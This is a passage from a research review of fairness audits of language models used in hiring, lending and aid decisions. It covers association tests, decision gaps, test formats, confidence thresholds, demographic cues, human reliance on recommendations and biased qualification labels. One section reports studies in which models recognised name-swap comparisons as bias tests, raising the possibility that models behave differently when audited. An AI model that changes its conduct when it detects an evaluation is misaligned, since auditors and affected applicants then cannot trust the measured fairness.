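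In the association test, each model saw only a person's surname and had to divide 100 points among possible answers about their university and secondary school, ordered by status. The test used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames were a control, because a model might respond to an elite surname just because it is unusual. All eight models gave significantly more points to high-status answers for elite surnames than for rare ones, so unusualness isn't the main explanation.

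To test the models' decisions, Abdullah X invented 192 profiles of people applying for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence. Every model scored three versions of each profile, one with an elite surname, one with a common surname and one with no name. The decision gap is the average difference in score between the elite and common versions.

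| Model | Association gap (points out of 100) | Decision gap (score points) | 95% interval | Decision gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | −0.01 | −0.35 to 0.32 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | +0.05 | −0.38 to 0.53 | +0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.07 | −0.66 to 0.44 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −1.37 | −4.06 to 1.12 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | +0.54 | −0.89 to 1.93 | +0.031 |
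| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.03 | −0.06 to 0.01 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | +0.15 | 0.01 to 0.29 | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −1.27 | −6.90 to 4.44 | −0.034 |

Across the eight models, the correlation between the association gap and the decision gap was 0.201, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.633). Gemini gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, yet its decision gap was practically zero. Only Llama 4 Maverick had a decision gap significantly different from zero, and it had one of the weakest associations.

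### "No correlation found" and "no correlation"

A p-value of 0.633 means that a correlation this large would be common even if the true one were zero. It doesn't mean that the true correlation is zero. To find the range of values that fit the data, one can transform *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)) = 0.204

standard error = 1/√(8 − 3) = 0.447.

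Taking 1.96 standard errors either side of the transformed estimate gives −0.673 to 1.080, which converts back to a 95% interval of −0.59 to 0.79 for the correlation. The data are therefore consistent with the association test being a good guide to which models favour elite surnames, but also with models that have stronger associations tending to favour those surnames less. Abdullah X accordingly says that the true correlation remains uncertain.

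Showing that there is practically no correlation requires a different kind of test. The researcher first decides which correlations are too small to matter, then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that range. If correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 don't matter, and the observed correlation is exactly zero, the test requires 44 models. Abdullah X applied this logic to the decision gaps, with a margin of 0.10 standard deviations set in advance. Five of the eight models had gaps reliably inside the margin. The other three were GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, whose intervals were too wide, and Llama 4 Maverick, whose gap was close to the margin.

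Even the sign of the correlation is unreliable. The correlation of 0.20 is based on gaps in raw score points, but the spread of scores varies widely between models. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick and about 37 for GPT-5.4 Nano. If the gaps are measured in standard deviations instead, the correlation is −0.19. If they are kept in raw points but GPT-5.4 Nano is excluded, it is −0.13.

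A more basic problem than the number of models is that their decision gaps differ no more than chance would produce. If each gap in the table is divided by its standard error and squared, the eight results add up to about 9. The average total for eight models with no true gap would be 8. If all the true gaps are zero, an association test has nothing to predict and the true correlation is undefined, so testing a hundred such models wouldn't settle the question either.

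The study shows that a strong association doesn't necessarily produce a gap in average scores. An auditor who saw Gemini's 62 points and reported discrimination in this task would have been wrong about the average. The study can't show whether, among models that do discriminate, those with stronger associations discriminate more, or whether a model with weak associations is safe to use.

### Why the decisions varied so little

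The decision task gave surnames little chance to affect the scores. The main version gave the models explicit weights for the evidence, and Gemini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the correct scores under those weights. Stereotypes can have more influence when there is little evidence, which is why BBQ includes questions whose context doesn't contain the answer. Abdullah X also ran a version without the weights and found no significant gap between elite and common surnames after correcting for the number of tests. But the profiles still contained the same evidence, and a recruiter with a vague job description may give a model much less information.

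Comparing elite with common surnames also misses effects that all names share. Qwen scored profiles with an elite or common surname about 3 points lower than profiles with no surname, and profiles with a rare surname about 6 points lower. These differences remained after the correction. Abdullah X interprets them as a response to the presence of a name, not to status.

A test that forces a choice may also measure something that a model wouldn't otherwise do. When the models could answer that a surname wasn't enough to judge by, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, DeepSeek and Qwen did so every time. Gemini inferred status from every elite surname and from none of the others. GPT-5.4 Mini's association gap of 40.8 therefore comes from a question that it doesn't answer when it can decline. In an exploratory round with different questions, its gap was 16.6. Encoding a stereotype, stating it and acting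 on it may be different things, and the format of the test affects which of them an auditor measures.

The study measures outcomes by an average score gap, δ. Scoring each profile under both surnames removes differences in quality between groups, but selection can still be unequal when δ is zero. The margin of 0.10 standard deviations isn't negligible for selection either. If scores are normally distributed and a quarter of applicants get a place, a shift of that size changes the selection rate by about 3 percentage points. Abdullah X has released the responses, so anyone could draw pools from them and calculate ΔDP.

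Repeat runs would also have shown how stable the scores are. They were planned, along with an English-language version, but both were cancelled when spending reached $7.10, above a preset limit of $6.75.

### Comparing names within a model

Researchers can compensate for the shortage of models by comparing names or prompts within each one. If a model associates one surname with wealth more strongly than another, it might also favour that surname more. Abdullah X paired ten elite surnames with ten common ones in each of eight models, which gives 80 points, and found a correlation of 0.065. If the points were independent, the 95% interval would run from −0.16 to 0.28, which would rule out a strong relationship. But the same surnames recur in every model. If the profiles were shared out evenly, each pair's decision gap is also based on only about 19 profiles, and noise in the outcome would pull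 the correlation towards zero here as well.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *MIRAGE*, propose a similar comparison for bias against Muslims. They give an average rank correlation of 0.34 over six models between how often a prompt leads to violent text about a Muslim person and how differently the model decides matched Muslim and non-Muslim cases. But they describe the numerical results in their draft as placeholders, so the 0.34 is not evidence for or against a link. The design also needs work, because the paper uses separate prompts for the decision tasks and the text completions and doesn't explain how a single prompt could have a score in both.

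A more informative study would start with models whose decisions are known to differ. The résumé data of Cyberey and colleagues would suit this, since the selection gaps there reached roughly 20 percentage points. Researchers could give the same ten models an association test on the same names, for instance by asking how competent or senior each person is likely to be, and compare the answers with ΔDP. With only ten models, this comparison could detect only a correlation above 0.63. But each model also has 100 names for each of eight groups, so researchers could check within each model whether the names with the most favourable associations are selected most often when the résumé is the same.

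## How the reference gap changes with the way the decision is made

A model's selection gap depends on choices that an auditor makes, although the comparisons so far treat it as a fixed quantity that a metric should predict. The model can rate applicants one at a time or rank them together, ties may or may not be allowed, and the application can signal race through a name, a dialect or an explicit statement. Cyberey and colleagues made one set of choices when they simulated their top-*k* selections. If another set would shrink or reverse the gap, a metric that passed their test could still mislead an employer who uses the model differently.

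### Separate ratings and side-by-side rankings

A similar reversal appears in Lukk's study of requests for financial help, where models rated Asian claimants slightly higher than white claimants but ranked them slightly lower. In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among several claimants. In transparent prompts, the requests differed only in the names. In disguised prompts, the requests also described different hardships, which Lukk balanced across the groups over the whole set of prompts.

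When transparent prompts varied race, the median model gave every claimant the same amount every time, but with disguised prompts it did so only 2% of the time. The average size of a model's gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102. Lukk concludes that audits using identical applications understate the disparities models produce under more realistic conditions.

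Some of that increase could be noise. Random error inflates averages that ignore the direction of a gap, as it does the squared gaps used in the ideal ranking of models, whereas an equal split has no random error. If every true gap were zero, a standard error of about $150 per model would still produce an average of $121. A placebo test, such as comparing arbitrary groups of names that all signal the same race, would show how much of the $121 is due to chance.

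*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) includes such a placebo and tests whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. The researchers put 40 different names on each of twelve applications in each field, so every group had the same applications. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 40,726 requests. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four applications at a time with ties allowed.

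The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men. If there were no real gaps, about two of the 36 would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. No comparison was significant after the correction. In the yes-or-no hiring task, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white applicants, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.5 to +0.2.

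Some of the 36 gaps may still be nonzero. The models rated Black applicants higher than white applicants by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 points in lending, about half of the 0.09 points that Lukk found for aid. The interval for lending, 0.016 to 0.074, implies a p-value of roughly 0.002. That would be significant in a study with one test, but if only one of 36 tests is significant, its p-value has to be below 0.0014.

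The main test looked for the reversal among Black job applicants. The difference between their advantage in ratings and their advantage in rankings was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this interval is wide enough to include a reversal of the size found for aid.

### Whether the audit could have found a gap

An auditor who finds no gap has to show that the procedure could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis detected them.

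| Planted disparity (standard deviations) | Recovered disparity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detects the two larger planted disparities but can't distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The largest demographic effect in the real rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, about the size of the smallest planted disparity. Planting disparities in the rankings also tests only the statistics. The researchers didn't measure whether the models first picked up the race that a name was supposed to signal.

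Their second check was an equivalence test, like the one Abdullah X applied to surnames. The researchers used a 90% confidence interval and took Lukk's published effects, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions, as the margins. For hiring ratings, the upper end of the interval is 0.047 + 1.645 × 0.023, or about 0.085, which is just below the 0.090 margin, so the test narrowly succeeds.

The first estimate from the hiring rankings was too imprecise. After seeing it, the researchers added 600 groups of four applications to the original 150, which narrowed the 90% interval to about −0.04 to +0.05, inside the margin. They didn't add any for lending or triage. The table gives the smallest gap that each part of the study had an 80% chance of detecting.

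| Field | Ratings (margin 0.090 points) | Rankings (margin 0.067 positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 | 0.251 with 150 groups, 0.074 with 750 |
| Lending | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.026 | 0.232 |

Precision improves with the square root of the number of groups, so detecting a gap of 0.067 positions would take roughly four times as many groups for lending and twelve times as many for triage.

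The hiring result is also limited because the narrowed interval is for Black applicants, whereas the margin of 0.067 comes from Lukk's Asian claimants. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants, so the absence of one in hiring doesn't contradict the aid study. Vohra and Ravikiran also ran the original aid requests on their own five models. Both effects had the same direction as before, but neither was significant. It is therefore unclear whether the reversal is specific to aid, to those materials or to the earlier models.

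### Ties and forced choices

The five models declared a tie every time the four applications differed only in names that signalled different races, and every time they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Lukk suggests that the equal splits in the aid study may occur because models detect an audit. The hobby result fits a simpler explanation, that models treat applications equally when they are equal in every relevant respect.

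However, it doesn't rule out detection. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models an open question about what a request was for, the models described 89% of the hobby comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, the same share as for race, and 2% of the disguised comparisons. A multiple-choice version was misleading, because the models picked "a test of fairness" for 70% of disguised comparisons and 74% of placebo ones, which contained no demographic contrast.

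Allowing ties may have removed much of the gap. Chen and Xiao's pairs of résumés showed that forbidding ties can create a gap. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) examine this effect on a larger scale in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, where they rewrite existing bias benchmarks in two forms. An isolated question asks, for example, whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher. A comparative question asks whether it should hire Mary or James and doesn't allow the answer "either". The parity gap is the rate at which a model favours one group minus the rate at which it favours the other.

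One of the benchmarks is about which group should receive something advantageous, so it is the closest of the set to an allocation task. On this benchmark, Llama 3.1 70B had almost no gap between women and men in the isolated version. In the comparative version, its gap was 0.77 in favour of women, so it chose the woman nearly nine times out of ten. Across ten models, the comparative gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.77 and was significantly larger than the isolated gap in eight of them.

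The isolated version can hide a preference, because a model that answers "Yes" for both Mary and James shows no gap. Yes-or-no audits may therefore be a poor reference for an employer with few vacancies. But the forced version may exaggerate the preference when applicants really differ. Marcuzzi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings mixed applications of different quality, so the models could use something other than the name to rank them.

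Reasoning before answering increased the bias that Marcuzzi and colleagues measured in comparative questions. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the rating advantage of Black applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. The two results don't conflict, because the second comes from isolated ratings in one field, but neither can substitute for the other.

### List order and uneven samples

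In the disguised rankings, the application that appeared first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest demographic effect. The difference between the two effects is too uncertain to show that order matters more, but order matters at least about as much as any group difference in the study. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the order so that every group was first equally often, so the order effect does not contribute to the group gaps. Recruitment software may list applicants by surname or date of application. If one group tends to appear earlier in such a list, the order effect creates a gap between groups that an audit with rotated order would miss.

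The study also reported an apparent racial gap that came from differences in the strength of the applications. With a reworded instruction, the models appeared to rate Black applicants 0.32 points lower than white applicants. In that part of the study, the schedule had put Black names on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the wording was −0.01. A simulation that draws résumés at random can have the same problem in small samples, so an auditor should check that each group's résumés are equally strong before using a gap as a reference.

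### From a small preference to a decision

The gap can also grow when software turns a probability into an answer. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six "decision models", language models that return a probability for each permitted answer so that an application can act on the most probable one. In one test, the models guessed who had written a child's phrase that gave no hint of the writer's gender. The model clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 relative to "boy", but when it chose one of the two, it chose "girl" 89% of the time.

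Taking the top answer exaggerates a small preference more when the preference is consistent across phrases. If the probability of "girl" had been exactly 0.59 for every phrase, "girl" would have been the top answer every time. If the probabilities were normally distributed around 0.59, "girl" would be the top answer in 99.9% of cases with a standard deviation of 0.03, in the observed 89% with 0.073, and in 67% with 0.20.

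The gap doesn't always grow. Havinga also used 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, transplant or visa, each with people of different ages and races. Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer than men, but the difference was at most 1.5 percentage points. Swapping a man for a woman changed the top answer in 1% to 3.5% of 3,150 pairs, mostly to "yes". One model, Jev, changed its answer in 1.4% of cases when given the same request again, so some of its changes after the swap are noise.

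Whether a small score difference matters depends on how many people are close to the cutoff. If one group's scores are all higher by a small amount δ, then at a threshold *t*

ΔDP(*t*) ≈ δ · *f*(*t*),

where *f*(*t*) is the density of scores at the threshold. Take δ = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.5. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density is 1 and the gap is one percentage point. If they all lie evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, the density is 10 and the gap is ten points. If they all lie above 0.9, everyone passes and there is no gap. Under a quota, the cutoff moves to wherever the last successful applicant is, and with bunched scores that is often in the middle of the bunch.

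Developers of decision models recommend acting only on confident answers. For *m* permitted answers with a highest probability of *p*, the confidence is

(*m* · *p* − 1) / (*m* − 1),

and Havinga used a minimum of 0.5, an example value from one developer. With two answers this requires a probability of at least 0.75, and with three answers at least 0.67. The test used 570 ambiguous questions from the BBQ benchmark, to which the correct response is "unknown". The table covers four models that often named a person anyway.

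| Model | Answers naming a person | Stereotyped share | Answers above the confidence threshold | Stereotyped share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite-switch | 347 | 76% | 212 | 85% |
| clef-flash | 190 | 76% | 79 | 85% |
| d1 | 124 | 72% | 30 | 67% |
| pplx-decider | 43 | 81% | 16 | 100% |

For granite-switch, the threshold removed about a third of the stereotyped answers (264 down to 180) and about three-fifths of the counter-stereotyped ones (83 down to 32). The software would therefore make fewer stereotyped decisions, but they would be a larger share of the decisions it still made. Whether an auditor reported an improvement would depend on which of these two measures they used.

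The effect on people also depends on what the application does with the answers it discards. In the loan and visa decisions, Havinga found only one pair in which the woman and the man received different answers that were both above the threshold. But a threshold could still produce a gap if women more often got an automatic "yes" while men in the same position had to wait for a manual review.

Even the software interface can change the outcome. On the same ambiguous questions, granite-switch named a person 61% of the time through its decision interface and 9% of the time in ordinary text. An audit of the text version would give little information about an application that uses the decision interface.

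### Which cue signals the group

Most of these audits signal race through names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names with dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels such as "User is a Black male". The study used 14.8 million prompts to ask GPT-5.2 and two smaller models for advice about healthcare, salaries and legal rights. The correct advice never depended on the user's race or gender.

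For each prompt, the researchers measured how far a cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. Names from different lists shifted answers almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was 0.84 between names and explicit labels for the same group, but averaged only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. Changing the type of cue altered the pattern of shifts more than changing the group did. The shifts for Black and white users had an average correlation of 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, compared with 0.66 for the same group across different types of cue.

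The gap between groups also depended on the cue. Black and white users mostly received similar answers when the cue was a name or an earlier conversation, but dialect and explicit labels often produced differences. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users with some cues and white users with others. Dialect changes the wording of the whole question, so part of its effect may come from unusual phrasing, not race. These users were asking for advice, not competing for places, so the study doesn't show how large selection gaps would be. It does limit what the null results by Vohra and Ravikiran can support, because those tests used only names, and a model that ignores the name on a résumé may still respond to the way the applicant writes.

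### Older and newer models

Reference gaps may also go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026) tested 14 models on yes-or-no decisions about 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was Black or white. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, called white applicants back 2.12 percentage points more often. Every model from 2024 or later had no significant gap or one in favour of Black applicants, which reached 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most newer models favoured women.

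The evidence for a change between generations includes only one older model, GPT-3.5, so the result could be peculiar to that model. The newer models also differ widely from one another. Llama 3.3 70B, released four months after Llama 3.1 8B, had no significant racial gap. Training methods may have reversed the bias, as the researchers suggest, but establishing a trend would require testing more models from 2023.

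To be valid, a metric therefore has to track a gap that may change sign from one release to the next. Updates can also reach an application without anyone changing its code. Havinga found that the address for the latest version of Jev had switched to a new release, and that the share of Jev's guesses about children's writing that were "non-binary" fell from 66% to 47% between the two versions.

### When a person makes the final choice

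In many companies a model only recommends candidates and a recruiter decides. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how much biased recommendations affect people's decisions. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, participants saw five applicants for a job and had four minutes to pick three. Two white applicants and two from one other group were qualified, with résumés of similar quality, and the fifth applicant was unqualified. The researchers simulated the recommendations and based the moderate level of bias on how three language models had ranked résumés.

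Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. If *p* is the share of decisions that select two white applicants, the selection rate is (1 + *p*)/2 for white applicants and (2 − *p*)/2 for the others, so ΔDP is *p* − 0.5. For high-status jobs, this gives the following gaps.

| Recommendations | Decisions with a white majority | ΔDP |
|---|---|---|
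| None | 49% | −1 point |
| Balanced | 49% | −1 point |
| Moderately in favour of white applicants | 75% | +25 points |
| Strongly in favour of white applicants | 90% | +40 points |
| Moderately in favour of the other group | 25% | −25 points |
| Strongly in favour of the other group | 9% | −41 points |

With moderate bias, the participants favoured white applicants about as often as the recommendations did. In the strongly biased conditions, the system recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other, a gap of 100 points. The gap in the participants' choices was about 40 points, but the rules of the task capped it at 50. Participants who called the recommendations poor still followed them to some extent. For high-status jobs, recommendations strongly biased against white applicants made these participants 45% less likely to choose a white majority than they had been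 without recommendations.

Professionals followed recommendations much less closely in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). In this experiment, 1,411 people from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real participants who had done a paid task, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. Some professionals saw grades from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality, and others saw grades from a "fair" system that didn't.

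Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair and generic systems equally often. Without a system, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic system, which itself favoured men.

Several differences could explain why the first group followed the recommendations so much more closely. Its members had little time and saw applicants of equal quality, so they had little reason to disagree with the system. The professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview scores, and they were told which system took gender and nationality into account. Neither experiment used live advice from a language model, and Gaudeul and colleagues used random forests, an older technique. A gap in recommendations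 does not become a gap in decisions at a fixed rate, so an auditor would have to measure the effect in each workplace.

### Evidence from real deployments

No published study appears to have compared the gap a language model shows in an audit with the gap in real hiring or lending decisions made with that model. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of software.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the audit that Stanford HAI describes. The vendor, pymetrics, scored applicants by how they played online games. The audit covered 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics staff had reached the same conclusion.

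American guidance applies the rule to each job separately, and the results by job differed from the overall result. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 that was still statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. An overall gap can therefore be a poor reference for individual jobs. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers examined seven of its models and found that the training procedure constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Real applicants can differ from the people in the training data, so a model that passes during training can still produce a gap in use. But those seven models may not be among the ones with adverse impact, so comparing the two studies doesn't directly test an audit against outcomes. The data also cover only the recommendations, not whom the employers hired.

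*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) follows applicants further through a hiring process. The audit covers about 497,000 entries from 2017 to 2022 at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search for candidates with a commercial platform and then choose a shortlist by hand. Overall results for women and men were statistically indistinguishable, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 79% of men's. The gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a reference gap measured in 2017 would have been about five times too large by 2022.

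The records can't show which step produced these gaps. The agency doesn't know how the platform matches candidates to jobs, doesn't record whom a search leaves out, and doesn't systematically collect information on what happens after the shortlist reaches the employer.

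## Equal opportunity gaps depend on who is counted as qualified

A gap in shortlisting rates, like the one in the Barcelona records, may partly reflect real differences between the candidates. ΔEO reduces this problem because it compares only qualified people. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender that knew exactly who would repay, and lent only to them, would always satisfy equal opportunity but would violate demographic parity whenever repayment rates differed between groups. In their data on 301,536 American credit scores, a lender that equalised approval rates among people who wouldn't default kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, while one that equalised them among all applicants kept 69.8%.

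Measuring an equal opportunity gap requires someone to decide who is qualified. Hardt and colleagues base their label on an event, failure to pay a debt for at least 90 days, but still warn that such a measurement can be unreliable or biased. For job applicants and essays, the label is usually someone's opinion.

### Two labels in one study

Cyberey and colleagues labeled each résumé by what they had told GPT-3.5 to write, so a résumé counts as qualified if they had asked for a strong one. They checked that the companies and universities were real, but they don't report asking recruiters whether the qualification levels were right.

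Mislabelling a résumé's qualification level does limited harm here because all eight groups share the same résumés. If a résumé labelled "high" is actually mediocre, it is mediocre under every name, so the error doesn't directly favour any group. The error can still change the size of ΔEO, since names have less influence when the high résumés are far better than the rest.

The essays lack this protection because each has only one writer. Native English speakers rated 140 essays from 0 to 100, and these ratings decide which essays count as qualified. The raters therefore share a first language with the comparison group. If they mark down phrasing typical of learners, the labels will reflect this, and a model that also marks it down may look fair.

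If the roughly 70 qualified essays are evenly spread, each group has six or seven, or about three per topic. With three essays, a group's selection rate among the qualified changes by 33 percentage points if one essay goes from always winning to never winning.

### When raters undervalue one group

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in each group are truly qualified. In group A, the raters mark all 50 as qualified, along with 10 people who aren't. In group B, they mark only 30 of the 50 as qualified. One model selects everyone the raters marked as qualified, while another selects everyone who is truly qualified.

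| Model | Selected from A | Selected from B | ΔEO, raters' labels | ΔEO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters | 60 | 30 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Selects the truly qualified | 50 | 50 | −0.17 | 0 |

The copying model has a ΔEO of 60/60 − 30/30 = 0 on the raters' labels, but 50/50 − 30/50 = 0.40 on the true labels. The correct model has no gap on the true labels, but its ΔEO on the raters' labels is 50/60 − 30/30 = −0.17, which looks like discrimination against A. An auditor who had only the raters' labels and relied on ΔEO would choose the copying model. Using ΔDP would lead the auditor to the correct model, but only because the two groups happen to be equally qualified.

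Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, derive what happens in the copying case. Let ε be the share of a group's truly qualified people whom the raters mark as unqualified. Let *s* be the model's selection rate among people the raters call qualified, and *r* its rate among those they call unqualified. If the model's decisions depend on true qualification only through the raters' labels, the selection rate among the truly qualified, known as the true positive rate, is

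TPR = (1 − ε) · *s* + ε · *r*.

If *s* and *r* are the same for both groups, the auditor sees no gap on the raters' labels, and the size of the true gap is

|ΔEO| = |*s* − *r*| · |ε(A) − ε(B)|.

The copying model has *s* = 1 and *r* = 0, and ε is 0 for A and 0.4 for B, which gives the gap of 0.40 in the table. The gap hidden by the biased raters' labels is smaller when a model follows those raters less closely. For example, a model that selected 80% of the people the raters call qualified and 20% of the others would have a true gap of 0.24.

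An auditor who knew ε could use the formula for TPR to correct the measured gap if Wang and colleagues' assumption held. They justify it by supposing that the model learned only from the raters' labels. A general-purpose chat model usually wasn't trained on those labels, and it may respond to merit that the raters missed. For the correct model above, the formula gives true positive rates of 83% for A and 71% for B, when both are 100%.

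A formula in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) suits the correct model better. It applies when, among people with the same true qualification, the raters' mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions. The rate on the raters' labels is then a weighted average of the model's selection rates for truly qualified and truly unqualified people. Of the A applicants whom the raters call qualified, one in six isn't, so the measured rate is 5/6 × 100% + 1/6 × 0% = 83%. An auditor choosing between the two formulas would have to know whether the model shares the raters' mistakes, and can't learn this from the raters' labels.

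### Bounds when nobody knows whom the raters missed

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, don't assume which qualified people the labels miss, so they obtain a range instead of a single answer. Suppose the raters call 30 people in group B qualified and overlook another 20 who are also qualified. The model selects 15 of the 30, a measured rate of 50%, and at least 20 people whom the raters call unqualified. The true rate is 15/50, or 30%, if the model selected none of the overlooked 20, and 35/50, or 70%, if it selected all of them. If group A's labels are correct and its rate is also 50%, the measured ΔEO is zero, but the true gap could be anywhere from −0.20 to +0.20.

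The true rate in B is below 50% unless the model selects overlooked people at least as often as recognised ones. That seems unlikely if the model's selections follow standards similar to the raters', so the true rate is probably higher in A than in B.

Fogliato and colleagues apply this reasoning to criminal justice, where arrests are used to measure crime. Their risk score, built from Pennsylvania sentencing data, seemed to overstate white offenders' risk relative to Black offenders' risk. The discrepancy could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders and no Black reoffenders had escaped arrest. They also reanalysed the COMPAS data, assuming that Black and white defendants actually reoffend at the same rate. The gaps in error rates grew for most ways of distributing the undetected offences.

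Employers face a different version of the problem, because they find out how well someone works only after hiring them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) covers the case in which an estimate replaces the missing label for each rejected person. The measured true positive rate then equals the true one multiplied by

truly qualified people / people whom the labels count as qualified.

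If an employer hires 20 of a group's 50 qualified applicants but estimates that only 10 of those it rejected were qualified, it will calculate its hiring rate for qualified applicants as 20/30, or 67%, when the true rate is 20/50, or 40%. Undercounting the qualified applicants it rejected makes the employer look fairer to that group.

Training a model to close a gap measured with biased labels can also do harm. Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of women's labels in a standard income dataset and trained a model to equalise true positive rates. The gap between women and men shrank from 4.7 percentage points to 1.8, but the model's false positive rate rose from 53% to 78% for women and from 47% to 84% for men. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that when labels are even fairly weakly biased against a group, it may be better to leave that group out of the training data.

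### Unequal rates with perfect labels

ΔEO can be large even if the labels are perfect and the employer applies the same threshold to everyone. Suppose each applicant's score is their true probability of being qualified, and the employer selects everyone who scores above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants scoring 0.8, all selected | 60 | 30 |
| Applicants scoring 0.3, all rejected | 40 | 70 |
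| Qualified people among the selected | 48 | 24 |
| Qualified people among the rejected | 12 | 21 |
| True positive rate | 48/60 = 80% | 24/45 = 53% |

ΔEO is +0.27, even though any two applicants with the same score are equally likely to be qualified and get the same decision. The gap arises because more of B's qualified people have low scores, where the employer can't tell them from the unqualified majority. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this infra-marginality and expect it whenever risk is distributed differently between groups.

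The problem can remain even when each group has the same number of qualified people. If half of A's applicants score 0.9 and half score 0.1, while half of B's score 0.6 and half score 0.4, each group has 50 qualified people and 50 selected. But the true positive rates are 90% for A and 60% for B, because the scores separate qualified from unqualified people less well in B.

To close the gap in the table by selecting more people from B, the employer would have to accept 40 of B's applicants who score 0.3 while rejecting all of A's applicants with that score. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) would treat those 40 acceptances as departures from fairness, since its ideal is a single threshold on true probabilities. Corbett-Davies and Goel likewise think it is often better to treat people with similar risk alike. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020)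 argues that different thresholds can be justified if errors do more harm to one group, but that this justification doesn't depend on how common the outcome is in each group.

Hardt and colleagues see more reason to equalise the rates. In their data, credit scores were less accurate for minority groups. Among people who wouldn't default, Black people were much less likely than white people to qualify for a loan under a single threshold. Equal opportunity shifts the burden of this inaccuracy from the borrowers to the lender, who can pay for better data.

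They also show that ΔEO reveals little about the cause of a gap. They construct two situations in which the score, the outcome and group membership have exactly the same joint distribution. In one, the score uses a trait that mainly identifies the group, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, it uses something that directly affects repayment, such as wealth. Only the first looks like profiling, but no test that uses only those three variables can tell the two situations apart.

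### Comparing like with like

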